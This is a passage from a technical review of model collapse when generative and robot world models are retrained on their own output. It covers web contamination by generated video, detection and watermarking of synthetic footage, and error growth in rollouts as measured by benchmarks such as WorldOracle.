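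Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the error floor but doesn't remove it unless their weight goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues find that mixing the two kinds of data over several rounds can reduce the damage, but this requires a supply of real data that grows at least as fast as the synthetic data. Poor synthetic data generally do more harm to a larger model, because it can learn the wrong rule in more detail. The theory predicts that this trend can reverse beyond a certain model size, which can be extremely large for big datasets, though some damage remains. Experiments with networks that read handwritten digits and with GPT-2 models trained on short stories support the theory.

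"Synthetic" is used unusually broadly here to mean any training data whose distribution differs from the real one. Simulation data from a physics engine would count, as would recordings from a robot with a badly calibrated camera. Under this definition, the floor also applies to a single pass, such as training a policy once on a mixture of real demonstrations and neural trajectories.

### Do the results contradict each other?

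In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as test error that grows without limit over the generations. Dohmatob and colleagues say a loop collapses when more data stop reducing the error. The accumulating regression collapses only by the second definition. Its error stays below 1.64 times that of the first model, but hundreds of additional batches leave the model slightly worse than it was at the start.

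*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) uses another criterion, under which a loop has collapsed if its estimates fail to converge to the truth. The accumulating regression also collapses by this criterion. Gerstgrasser and colleagues noted that the literature also uses "collapse" for models that concentrate on one or a few outputs, come to produce uniformly random outputs, or amplify their predecessors' artefacts.

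*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) criticizes researchers for often leaving out how long the deterioration takes. It revisits the loop in which a model copies the frequencies of separate outcomes until only one is left. The expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the number of samples per generation multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how varied it is. For large datasets, this takes so long that total collapse poses almost no present threat, if the simple model is taken at face value.

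They add that one might instead care about the loss of tail information. For robots, the time until that loss matters more than the time until total collapse. A rare event can disappear in the first generation, so a loop could be thousands of generations away from total collapse and already have lost the information about how a wet peach behaves.

So the theorems are compatible, and the dispute is about which question matters. A bound on the error is useful to someone worried that generated video on the web will ruin future models. A robotics team usually wants to know whether another million generated clips will improve its policy, and the bound only guarantees that the policy won't become much worse.

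### When new real data keep arriving

Most teams keep recording real data. Two studies from 2026 analyse training loops in which every new batch mixes fresh real data with output from the latest model. Each batch is added to one growing pool, and nobody can tell which data is real and which is generated.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, work out how fast the plain average of the pool approaches the true mean. If a share $\alpha$ of each new batch is generated, the squared error after $t$ rounds is, up to constant factors,

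$$\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{t^{2(1-\alpha)}}.$$

As long as less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls as $1/t$, the usual rate for real data, so halving it takes twice as many rounds. Above one half, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many rounds at 75% generated data and 32 times as many at 90%. At 99% it takes about $10^{15}$ times as many, so learning has effectively stopped. When all the new data are generated, the error levels off at the familiar factor of $\pi^2/6$.

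Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact criterion for when a bell curve fitted to such a pool converges to the real one. Let $n_t$ be the size of the new batch in round $t$, $\alpha_t$ its generated share, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool once the batch is in it. The fit converges if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty.$$

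In the sum, the term for each round is the real data recorded in that round as a share of the whole pool. If real data makes up a constant share of each batch, at any value above zero, the sum is infinite and the fit converges, though convergence may be extremely slow when more than half of each batch is generated. The fit also converges if the real share shrinks to zero slowly enough.

With batches of constant size, the terms behave like $(1-\alpha_t)/t$. If the real share falls as $1/\log t$, it is about 22% in the hundredth batch and 11% in the ten-thousandth, and the fit still converges. If it falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, it is 10% in the hundredth batch and 1% in the ten-thousandth, and the fit gets stuck at a wrong answer. The total number of real recordings still grows without limit in the second case, but they arrive too late to shift a pool already full of generated data. A robotics team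 that plans to correct its world model with real footage later would need more footage the longer it waited.

This result is compatible with the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found, where any constant share of synthetic data keeps the error from reaching zero, because the two analyses use different generators. In their analysis, the generator's wrong rule never changes, so $c^2$ stays the same. Turgeman and Tirer refit the generator in every round on a pool that contains more and more real data, so its gap from the truth shrinks along with the error. A bell curve can also represent their real data exactly. If developers freeze a world model after training, or its architecture cannot represent contact properly, further rounds won't close its gap from the truth, so the error again cannot reach zero.

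On more complicated tasks, simple pooling can fail even when real data keep coming. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that has to find a threshold on a line, such as how far off-centre the gripper can be before the peach slips. The learner picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the pool. Real examples carry the correct outcome, and generated ones carry whatever the previous model predicted. Once more than half of the new data are generated, the error can stop falling, because generated examples that repeat an early mistake may outnumber the real ones. They prove that other algorithms can still learn the threshold at any level of contamination if computing time is not a constraint.

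A team that knows which of its data are real has a simpler option, which is to give them more weight. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* finds that this works considerably better than naive pooling. It also finds that when each round uses equal amounts of real and generated data, the best weight is related to the golden ratio. A short calculation shows how. Suppose each round averages a fresh real batch, with weight $w$, and an equally large batch from the previous model, and discards everything else. If $s$ is the squared error of one real batch on its own, the long-run error $V$ satisfies

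$$V = w^2 s + (1-w)^2 (V + s).$$

The smallest $V$ is about $0.62s$, at $w = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2 \approx 0.618$. Equal weights give $0.67s$, and using only the fresh real batch gives $s$. Generated data help here because they carry some information from real batches that the team has thrown away. If the team had kept those batches, it could have averaged them directly and achieved an even smaller $V$.

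### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

You can't tell from averages and error bounds whether slips survive. Running a loop for many generations to find out takes a lot of compute, particularly for video models. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) tries to forecast the outcome from separate single-generation runs.

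In the main set-up, each model trains on 128 examples, some of them fresh real examples and the rest generated by the previous model. The researchers sometimes also add random noise to the generated examples before retraining. They define a rare region, such as all images that a classifier labels as a bag, and within it a core of the most typical cases. They count the loop as a failure if, after six rounds of retraining, the model generates the core less than half as often as it occurs in the real data.

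The forecast estimates the risk of failure after six rounds without running all six. Probability theory gives the exact chance that the next training set contains any particular number of rare examples, and the single-generation runs show how often a model generates rare cases after training on that many. Zhang and colleagues chain these together to calculate the risk.

They tested the method on ten kinds of generative model with two-dimensional data. For nine of them, the average error in forecasting core failure was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, it was 16.4 points, because the model's response changed from one generation to the next as it produced more and more outliers. A short trial chain revealed the problem. Video world models often use diffusion, so anyone applying the forecast to one would need to run such a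 trial first.

One of their image experiments shows that counting the images in a category can be misleading. With noise added to the generated data, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had caused the classifier to label images of other things as bags, and had made the real bags less typical. Likewise, the number of "slips" in generated videos could stay steady while fewer of them resembled slips on the real arm. These experiments used small images and tiny training sets, and Zhang and colleagues did not test video or robot data.

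### How well do the assumptions fit a robot?

Some of the favourable assumptions are easier to meet in a robotics laboratory than on the web. A team knows which clips came from its cameras, so it can keep them, set their share of each training run and give them more weight. In joint retraining, the arm also produces new real recordings every round, as Turgeman and Tirer's criterion requires. However, these recordings may not make up half of each batch, because generated rollouts are much easier to produce.

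The theory also assumes that each new real sample is drawn from the distribution the model is supposed to learn. That is harder to defend for a robot, because the current policy determines what the cameras record. The share of real data can look adequate even when part of the task has no new real data. The original recordings may then be the only real evidence about that part.

The regression result also relies on real inputs, because every generation predicts outcomes for the same $T$ measured grasps and only the outcomes are generated. In a generated rollout, both the input and the outcome may be wrong after the first second of video. The noise in the regression averages out over many examples, but a systematic error, such as a peach that always sticks to the gripper, does not.

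The formulas apply to independent samples, and robot datasets contain fewer of these than their frame counts suggest, because a ten-second recording contains hundreds of nearly identical frames of one grasp. For 1,000 recordings of the same bowl, the $T$ in the regression formula is closer to 1,000 than to several hundred thousand, and it may be lower still if the same operator made them all in one afternoon.

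Developers also rarely train on an unaltered sample of a world model's output. They may use guidance, which makes rare outputs rarer, or keep only the clips in which the robot succeeds. The guarantees above don't account for either practice. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical regularity conditions on the model's estimates. Nobody has established that large video models satisfy them. None of these theorems specifies how much real data would be enough for a loop in which each new policy changes what the cameras record.

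## Will generated images and video on the web degrade the next world models?

Developers pretrain world models partly on large video collections from the web, where many clips carry no reliable record of their origin, so generated footage can enter the training data unintentionally. This has already happened with still images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) shows output from four image generators, including StyleGAN and DALL-E, in LAION-5B, a web collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The paper's few examples don't establish what share of the collection is generated, and the harm depends heavily on that share.

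### Three loops for faces and digits

Alemohammad and colleagues call the decline over generations Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease, and studied it in three kinds of training loop. In a fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on the output of earlier models. A synthetic augmentation loop adds the same real images in every generation. A fresh data loop adds new real images in each generation, so it is the closest of the three to repeated web scraping.

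They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, roughly the share of the variety in real images that the model covers. Both fell in the fully synthetic loop. A faint cross-hatched pattern in faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, grew stronger with each generation. A diffusion model of handwritten digits produced illegible digits by the tenth generation.

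The usual sampling settings favour clean, typical images. With these settings, the digits stayed legible, but by the tenth generation the model produced little more than one version of each digit. Checking the images one at a time would not have revealed this loss of variety.

A bell curve shows why this loss is so fast. Suppose biased sampling keeps only a fraction $b$ of the curve's variance, and each model refits the curve without bias. After $t$ generations the expected variance is

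$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = b^t\,\sigma_0^2.$$

At $b = 0.8$, about 11% of the variance is left after ten generations. Larger batches slowed the collapse in the earlier calculations, which assumed unbiased sampling. Batch size doesn't appear in this formula, so a web-scale dataset gives no protection against this kind of loss.

Keeping all the real faces slowed the decline of StyleGAN2 but didn't stop it, even though this loop also kept the output of every earlier generation. The experiment ran for too few generations to show whether the decline would continue or slowly level off, so it can't establish Alemohammad and colleagues' conclusion that fixed real data only delay an inevitable decline. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes loops stabilised with fixed real data as levelling off at a lower quality than the first model's.

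The fresh data loop did level off, and its final quality didn't depend on how good the first model was. The bell curve again gives a feel for the numbers. If a share $p$ of each very large training set is real and the rest comes from biased sampling, the variance settles at

$$\sigma_\infty^2 = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,b}\,\sigma_0^2.$$

With $b = 0.8$, the model keeps 98% of the variance when 90% of the data are real, 83% when 50% are real, and 36% when 10% are real.

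Generated data can also help a fresh data loop when samples are limited, as in the golden-ratio calculation. In simulations with biased sampling, Alemohammad and colleagues found that generated data helped up to a certain amount and did harm beyond it. That limit stopped growing as the supply of real data increased, so the tolerable ratio of generated to real data shrank. Generated data are therefore more likely to help a robotics laboratory with few real examples than a company with a web-scale video collection.

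### Copying instead of generating

The total loss of variance can take so many generations that it hardly matters in practice. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports that diffusion models start copying their training images much sooner. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10, replaced the data with the model's output, and repeated. The distance from each generated image to the nearest image in that round's training set fell almost exponentially over the rounds. A model that began with 32,768 real images generated new ones at first, but after several rounds it could only copy its training images. With 1,024 real images, the model copied from the start.

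The generated images had formed many tight clusters that together still covered about the same range as before. Entropy, estimated from the distances between neighbouring images, fell sharply and tracked the copying closely, while variance tracked it much less well. Similarly, 10,000 generated clips of the fruit bowl could include grasps at every height and angle and still be near copies of a few hundred clips. A developer who plotted only the heights and angles would see a wide spread and miss the repetition.

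Guidance makes this worse. In a test on handwritten digits, it produced clearer images, but the images of each digit soon became nearly identical. Lowering guidance doesn't fully solve the problem. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) repeatedly fine-tunes a text-to-image model on its own output and finds collapse at both low and high guidance, with a milder decline at a moderate setting.

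### What diffusion models lose first

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, which leaves a trace of noise in the image. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that stopping early is enough to make a training loop drift, even if the network learns perfectly and has unlimited data.

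In their loop, a share $\alpha$ of each training set is fresh real data, and the rest comes from the latest model. Write $t_0$ for the point at which the sampler stops, and $B_j$ for the real distribution after $j$ doses of the noise that one such early stop leaves behind. The loop converges to

$$p_\infty = \alpha B_1 + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,B_2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2 B_3 + \cdots$$

This is a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the real distribution. A copy that has passed through $j$ generators has had noise added $j$ times, and its weight shrinks as $j$ grows because fresh data keep diluting it.

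To find out which features suffer most, Khelifa and colleagues split the real distribution into components of increasing degree. Low degrees describe the average and the overall spread. High degrees describe finer structure, such as tails and separate peaks. One round keeps a fraction $r = e^{-nt_0/2}$ of a component of degree $n$, and in the long run the loop keeps

$$m = \frac{\alpha r}{1-(1-\alpha)r}.$$

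The following values come from this formula.

| Fresh real data in each round | Long-run share kept if one round removes 1% | Long-run share kept if one round removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | 82% |
| 10% | 91% | 47% |
| 1% | 50% | 8% |

The right-hand column corresponds to a degree about ten times that of the middle column. With little fresh data, the loop can preserve the average grasp and most of the spread but lose the structure that separates a firm grip from a near miss. If two outcomes form separate peaks in the distribution, enough passes through a generator merge them into one.

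In the earlier calculation for a growing pool, any constant share of real data eventually led to the right bell curve. Here a constant share leaves a permanent error because every generator adds noise. Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping closer to the end of the denoising process with each new generation. In theory, this removes the accumulated error, but instability near the end limits how quickly developers can move the stopping point. Current samplers also correct for some of the leftover noise, so the size of the effect in a commercial video model is unknown.

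Khelifa and colleagues call the loop a low-pass filter because of how it acts on the degrees above, not on visual detail. The leftover noise adds fine grain to an image rather than blurring it. When they retrained a model on CIFAR-10 for eight generations, the images did lose fine detail, fastest when fresh data were scarce. They attribute that loss to errors in the learned network, which also accumulate through the loop. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets a minimum on such errors in one generation and then follows that minimum through the loop.

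### How much contamination does harm?

In theory, the damage increases gradually as the share of real images falls, but *Nepotistically Trained Generative-AI Models Collapse* (2023) found collapse at every mixture it tested. The study repeatedly retrained Stable Diffusion on a mix of real faces and faces it had generated, and the images were highly distorted by the fifth round. Retraining on real faces alone caused no decline. Curating the generated images before retraining didn't slow the collapse.

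One of those mixtures contained 25% generated images, or one for every three real ones. In the experiments by Bertrand and colleagues, a diffusion model of faces stayed stable at that ratio. The starting point may explain the difference, because their theorem assumes a first model that already fits the real data well, while Stable Diffusion was a general image generator before it was retrained on faces.

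Models that don't generate anything seem to tolerate more generated training data than models that do. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarises an earlier test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three image classifiers lost little accuracy when up to 40% of their training images were generated. They lost 10 to 15 percentage points at 80%, and accuracy fell to 15% when all the images were generated. The test covered only one round of training, so errors could not build up over generations.

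*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) is also more optimistic about loops. It concludes from theory and experiments that recursive training can survive contamination as long as every round includes real data, and that generated content on the web need not make models worse over time. This is compatible with the permanent error in the diffusion analysis, since a model can avoid getting worse over time and still be worse than one trained on real data alone. Web-scale developers keep getting fresh real video, so total collapse is unlikely for them, and a lasting loss of rare events is the more plausible risk.

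The web also connects many developers, each of whom may train on the others' output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, treat models as points in a network and the flow of generated data as weighted arrows between them. Each model has an amplification factor $\beta$, which limits how much retraining can enlarge a small disturbance that arrives through generated data. If two models take all their generated data from each other, the condition for stability becomes

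$$\beta_1 \beta_2 < 1.$$

A model with $\beta_1 = 1.5$ can therefore form a stable pair with one that has $\beta_2 = 0.5$, since the product is 0.75. More generally, instability requires a cycle through which a disturbance can return to its source. If a robotics company trains on web video but publishes none of its generated clips, its models can pick up other models' errors without passing any back.

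Wei and colleagues also find that models trained on different real data become more alike as they exchange generated data. If this holds for world models, two systems trained in different kitchens would gradually become less useful as checks on each other.

### What image results imply for motion and contact

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have retrained a video generator or an action-conditioned world model on its own output over several generations and measured the result. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey from that month, lists collapse as a risk of self-training on generated video, which is expected to reduce diversity and strengthen biases. It adds that small errors early in a long video can dominate the later frames. This rollout drift is separate from collapse, but it would make contaminated data worse, because the ends of long generated clips would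 contain more errors than their beginnings.

*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) provides the nearest evidence on motion. It fine-tuned a generator of human movement on its own output for 50 generations and studied the effect of correcting the generated movements before the next round. Human movement, like video, has to be consistent over time, but the experiment doesn't test how objects respond to contact, such as whether a peach deforms when fingers close on it.

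*Generative Ghost* (2025) measured how generated training videos affect retrieval models, which find videos that match a text query. It didn't measure the effect on generators. When the researchers replaced 1,800 of 9,000 real training videos with generated counterparts, retrieval performance didn't suffer, but the models ranked generated videos noticeably higher than before. This preference grew as the generated share rose to 80%. A developer who used such a model to pick training clips from the web could therefore raise the share of generated footage without intending to.

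Some of the image results should carry over to video. The mathematics of vanishing tails and biased sampling applies to any distribution, whether the samples are numbers, images or clips. The cross-hatched faces also show that a training loop can amplify a systematic flaw, so a loop could do the same to a flaw in video, such as a peach that sticks to the gripper on contact.

These experiments are much less useful for predicting how fast world models would decline. Most used small images and small models, and they scored images individually. Scoring the frames of a video separately ignores their order, so it can't detect a peach that moves before the hand touches it. Contact is also brief. A slip may last a few frames of a ten-second clip, so average video quality could hold steady after slips had become unrealistic.

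Robot developers have an advantage because web video rarely comes with robot commands, so contamination mainly affects pretraining, and developers then adapt the model to real recordings from their robot. How much that adaptation repairs is uncertain. When the Stable Diffusion researchers retrained a damaged model on real images only, it recovered only partially. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* calls recovery from collapse nearly impossible. A developer who has kept an earlier, undamaged copy of the model can go back to it, but only after noticing the damage.

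### Can developers keep generated footage out?

The simplest protection is to use old footage, because a clip recorded before video generators existed can't contain their output. But an archive of old footage doesn't grow, so a developer who took real data only from such an archive would be running the training loop with fixed real data, and would have no footage of newer robots, rooms or products.

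Developers can check recent footage for marks of origin. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited, but the record can be lost when a platform re-encodes the video or someone records it from a screen. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the frames themselves, but this identifies only the output of generators that add it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026. The requirement can increase the share of new clips that carry a mark, but it can't label the unmarked clips already online. Developers therefore have good reason to exclude a clip marked as generated, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that a camera recorded the clip.

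Alemohammad and colleagues warn that a training loop might amplify watermarks, which are hidden artefacts, just as it amplified the cross-hatching. This could happen if many marked clips got past the filter.

Detectors look for traces that generators leave unintentionally. *GenVidBench* (2025) provides 6.78 million videos for developing and testing detectors, including output from 11 generators. *Preserving Forgery Artifacts* (2026) trains a detector on output from 15 generators built between 2023 and 2025, and matches the real videos to the generated ones in resolution, length and encoding. Without such matching, a detector could score well just by recognising a file format. Videos from generators released after the training data were collected remain harder to detect.

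A detector's usefulness depends on both of its error rates and on how common generated video is. Suppose 5% of a million clips are generated, and a detector catches 90% of the generated clips but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It removes 45,000 generated clips and 47,500 real ones, and the generated share falls from 5% to about 0.6%. Losing a twentieth of the real footage is acceptable if the losses are random, but it does more harm if the detector tends to flag fast, blurred moments of contact, which matter most for training a robot's world model. Some clips also don't fit either of the detector's two labels because, as *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* points out, people increasingly produce material together with AI.

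NVIDIA's report on Cosmos 3 describes synthetic data that the company added on purpose. To judge accidental contamination, outsiders would need developers to disclose the estimated share of generated clips before and after filtering, and the detector's error rates on similar footage.

Screening a whole collection can be easier than judging each item, because errors on individual items average out. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) does this for English text. It combines the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and the disagreement between several language models about how predictable the text is into a score, which it uses to measure how far a collection lies from a sample written before generated text became widespread. The first method for setting the threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended, until it was recalibrated. In a small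 fine-tuning test, contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing too much text risked doing harm. A version for video would need different statistics, perhaps of motion, and its own archive of older footage.

Developers can also reduce the damage without knowing which items are generated. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* selects training images that lie far from one another, which breaks up the clusters that lead to copying. On a set of faces, 65% of the images it selected in the eighth round were real, without any labels to identify them, compared with the 12.5% expected from random selection. In one comparison, the method reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, from 75.7 to 44.7. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* uses generated images as negative guidance, steering the model away from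 its own typical errors. It reports that this fully prevents the decline in a loop with fixed real data.

Selecting for distance takes a lot of computation even for small images, and the researchers warn that it can spread the data too widely. Video adds another problem because rare real events and rare glitches both lie far from their neighbours. A method that looks only at distance would keep a clip of a peach slipping from someone's hand, but also one of a peach passing through the side of a bowl.

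## How closely do generated rollouts match what a real robot does?

Even a world model trained once, entirely on real recordings, can generate rollouts that differ from what the robot would do. Some errors build up as the video gets longer, while others appear within seconds, often when the gripper touches an object.

### Why errors grow along a rollout

During training, a world model usually predicts each chunk of video from the recorded frames before it, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts a robot's fingers closing on a peach, it receives real frames of the approach, so any errors it made in predicting the approach have no effect. Teacher forcing is efficient because it allows training to run in parallel, while generation has to proceed in order (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Video Generation Models as World Models*). During a rollout, the model has only its own frames to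 build on, which causes rollout drift. *Next Forcing* (2026) calls this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

A short calculation shows how far the errors can grow. Let $e$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can enlarge a difference between two starting states. If the generated state is a distance $d_k$ from the real one after $k$ steps, the next step enlarges that distance to at most $L\,d_k$ and adds at most $e$:

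$$d_{k+1} \le L\,d_k + e.$$

A rollout that starts from a correct state therefore has an error after $H$ steps of at most

$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

When $L = 1$, the sum equals $H$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) gives the bound as a sum. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived an earlier version for models that predict probability distributions.

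| Growth factor $L$ | Largest error after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5$e$ | 9.9$e$ |
| 1.0 | 10$e$ | 50$e$ |
| 1.1 | 16$e$ | 1,164$e$ |

With $L = 0.9$, the error never exceeds $10e$, no matter how long the rollout is. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes the same three cases: the error stays controlled when $L < 1$, grows at most linearly when $L = 1$, and has a bound that grows geometrically when $L > 1$.

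These are worst cases. The total error reaches the bound only if the model makes its largest error at every step, always in the direction that later steps enlarge most. Real errors partly cancel, and the width of the picture limits how far out of place a generated peach can be.

The growth factor also changes during a task. While the arm moves through empty air, an error of two millimetres in the peach's position stays at about two millimetres. When the fingers close, the same error can determine whether the peach ends up in the gripper or in the bowl. A single $L$ has to be large enough for that moment, so it greatly overstates the growth everywhere else. The bound is more useful as a warning that a small error in predicting the next chunk from real frames doesn't guarantee an accurate rollout a minute later.

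Many methods therefore keep rollouts short, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Another option is to take fewer, longer steps. Song and colleagues train a model to predict a whole sequence of future states in one call, as compressed codes rather than video, so errors can't feed into later predictions within that sequence. But a longer sequence extends further past the last known state, so each call may have a larger error.

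### Training a model to continue from its own frames

Developers can also make training more like generation. Diffusion Forcing, for example, adds a different amount of noise to each training frame, so the model learns to predict from imperfect context. *In-Context Forcing* (2026) criticises this approach because the context still comes from real footage. Random noise in a real frame doesn't closely resemble the model's own mistakes, such as a peach that has become too small.

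In Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model generates the earlier chunks of a video itself during training and learns to continue from them. According to *Connected Self Forcing* (2026), two other networks guide the training, one pretrained to represent real video and one that tracks the model's current output. The difference between them determines how the model should change each chunk.

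This makes the generated video more realistic as a whole, but a robot simulator also has to show what particular commands do. *XPACE* (2026), a report from XPENG Robotics on a world model for its humanoid robot, therefore compares each predicted chunk of video with what the robot's camera recorded. Only the first frame of context is real. The training set includes generated frames, but only as context. The model still learns to predict the recording, so this isn't the recursive training that leads to model collapse.

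XPENG adapted a procedure from *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) that runs the model twice. The first run generates the context without updating the model. The second run processes that context again and updates the model based on its errors on later video, which trains it to store the context in a useful form.

XPENG measured the effect with PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy in which one extra decibel means about a fifth less squared error. On 193-frame videos, PSNR rose from 16.94 to 17.83 decibels for familiar kinds of task and from 17.74 to 18.75 for unfamiliar ones. For the familiar tasks, the typical pixel error fell from about 14% of the full brightness range to about 13%. The adapted model was also about three times as fast because it used 8 denoising steps per chunk instead of 50.

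Some of this gain may come from additional training, which the baseline did not receive. It's also unclear whether the method slowed the growth of error or just made every chunk more accurate. If it mainly slowed the growth, the gain should be larger on longer videos. From 97 to 193 frames, the gain rose from 0.73 to 1.01 decibels on unfamiliar tasks but fell from 1.10 to 0.89 on familiar ones. The longer test had only 33 videos, so neither change is strong evidence.

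### Replaying real commands in seven models

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rollouts with recordings of a real robot. The world model received only the first image of a recording and the complete sequence of commands, and generated the whole episode from these.

The benchmark has 335 episodes. People operated the AgiBot G2 robot in 100 of them, operated a two-armed robot called YAM in 75, and used their own hands in another 100. Each of these 275 episodes lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail. In the remaining 60 episodes, which are much shorter, a policy controlled the AgiBot G2. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening or closing drawers.

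Duan and colleagues use four metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Physical state correctness measures the outcome of each attempt. GPT-5.5 writes short statements about the last real frame, such as "The banana is on the table", and then judges whether the generated frame satisfies them.
- Interaction spatial alignment checks whether the arm and the objects stay in the right place throughout. A typical offset of up to 30 pixels counts as accurate, and one of 150 pixels or more scores zero.
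- Key interaction area fidelity compares the appearance of the arm and objects and ignores the background.
- Multi-view action coherence checks the arm's position in three camera views, for models that generate all three.

In a study to validate the metrics, 119 people viewed pairs of generated videos along with the real one. Their choices agreed with the metrics in 88% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the metric.

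Five of the seven models ran on the AgiBot G2, after training on about 30 hours of recordings from that robot. The overall score below is the average of the outcome, alignment and fidelity scores.

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 72.54 | 60.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 53.12 | 33.43 |
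| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 53.32 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 51.15 | 38.31 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 55.64 | 42.06 |

The decline is steeper than the full-episode scores show, because those scores include the first 30 seconds. If every part of an episode counts equally, the remaining minute and a half would score about 17 for Cosmos 3, 19 for DreamDojo and 60 for GE-Sim 2.0. The ranking also changes, with IRASim having the lowest overall score in the first 30 seconds but the second highest over full episodes. A short test could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model for long rollouts.

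Some of the decline probably comes from early mistakes about outcomes, not from a gradual loss of image quality. The recorded commands don't adapt to what the model generates. If the real peach moved to the table but the generated one stayed in the bowl, the next commands send the robot to reach for a peach that isn't there. One wrong grasp can make several later attempts fail.

The benchmark has only one recording of each command sequence, so a faithful model could lose points for generating a different outcome that was also possible. This matters for borderline grasps but can't explain why scores fall so much as rollouts get longer.

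GE-Sim 2.0 clearly did best on this robot, but the test can't show why. Drawing the commanded pose into each camera view may help it place the arm correctly, but its developers had also pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, which resembles the test robot. On the less similar YAM, it led the next-best model by 7 points in the first 30 seconds, compared with 20 on this robot. Over full YAM episodes, Cosmos 3 had a higher outcome score than GE-Sim 2.0, 63 to 49.

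Duan and colleagues caution that the models also differ in architecture, memory and pretraining, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one design choice. Scores for different robots aren't directly comparable, because the YAM models were trained on public data that was less similar to the test data, and the models tested on human hands had no extra training. Several of the researchers work at AgiBot, which makes the G2, or at NVIDIA, which developed Cosmos 3 and DreamDojo. They have released the data and code, so others can repeat the test.

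### An accurate arm and a wrong outcome

The models predict the arm's movement much better than the movement of objects. In the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm alignment but 45.4 for object alignment. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model showed this gap on every robot and on human hands. The gap is expected, because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while an object's movement depends on contact, friction and weight.

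In one example, a generated arm followed the recorded movement closely, with an alignment score of 80.8, but the model left open a drawer that the real robot had closed, so its outcome score was zero. In another, the model correctly showed a gripper holding a yellow towel, but the arm and towel took a different path from the recorded one, and alignment was only 9.7.

In the episodes where a policy chose the commands, better alignment also didn't bring clearly better outcomes. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 78.7 on alignment and IRASim scored 51.6. On outcomes, IRASim scored 62.2 and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.0, with margins of error of about 7 points each, so neither was clearly better. A developer who checks only that the generated arm follows its commands would learn little about whether the model gets the grasp right.

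The outcome scores include statements about objects that the robot never touched, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that the model predicted 60% of the grasps correctly. If a bowl holds a peach and a banana and the robot reaches only for the peach, a model can get credit for leaving the banana where it was.

### Why a missed grasp can turn into a success

In another WorldOracle example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated gripper picks it up. *MiraBench* (2026), another test of action-conditioned world models, calls this tendency optimism bias. In one of its cases, the instruction specified that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a successful lift.

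The likely cause is the shortage of failures in robot datasets, which *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) calls "heavily biased toward successful demonstrations". Suppose a gripper closes near a peach 1,000 times in the training recordings and lifts it 980 times. A model that ignores the exact position of the fingers and always generates a lift is right 98% of the time, so training does little to make it learn what distinguishes the other 20 attempts. This happens when the model is first trained on real data, before any recursive training.

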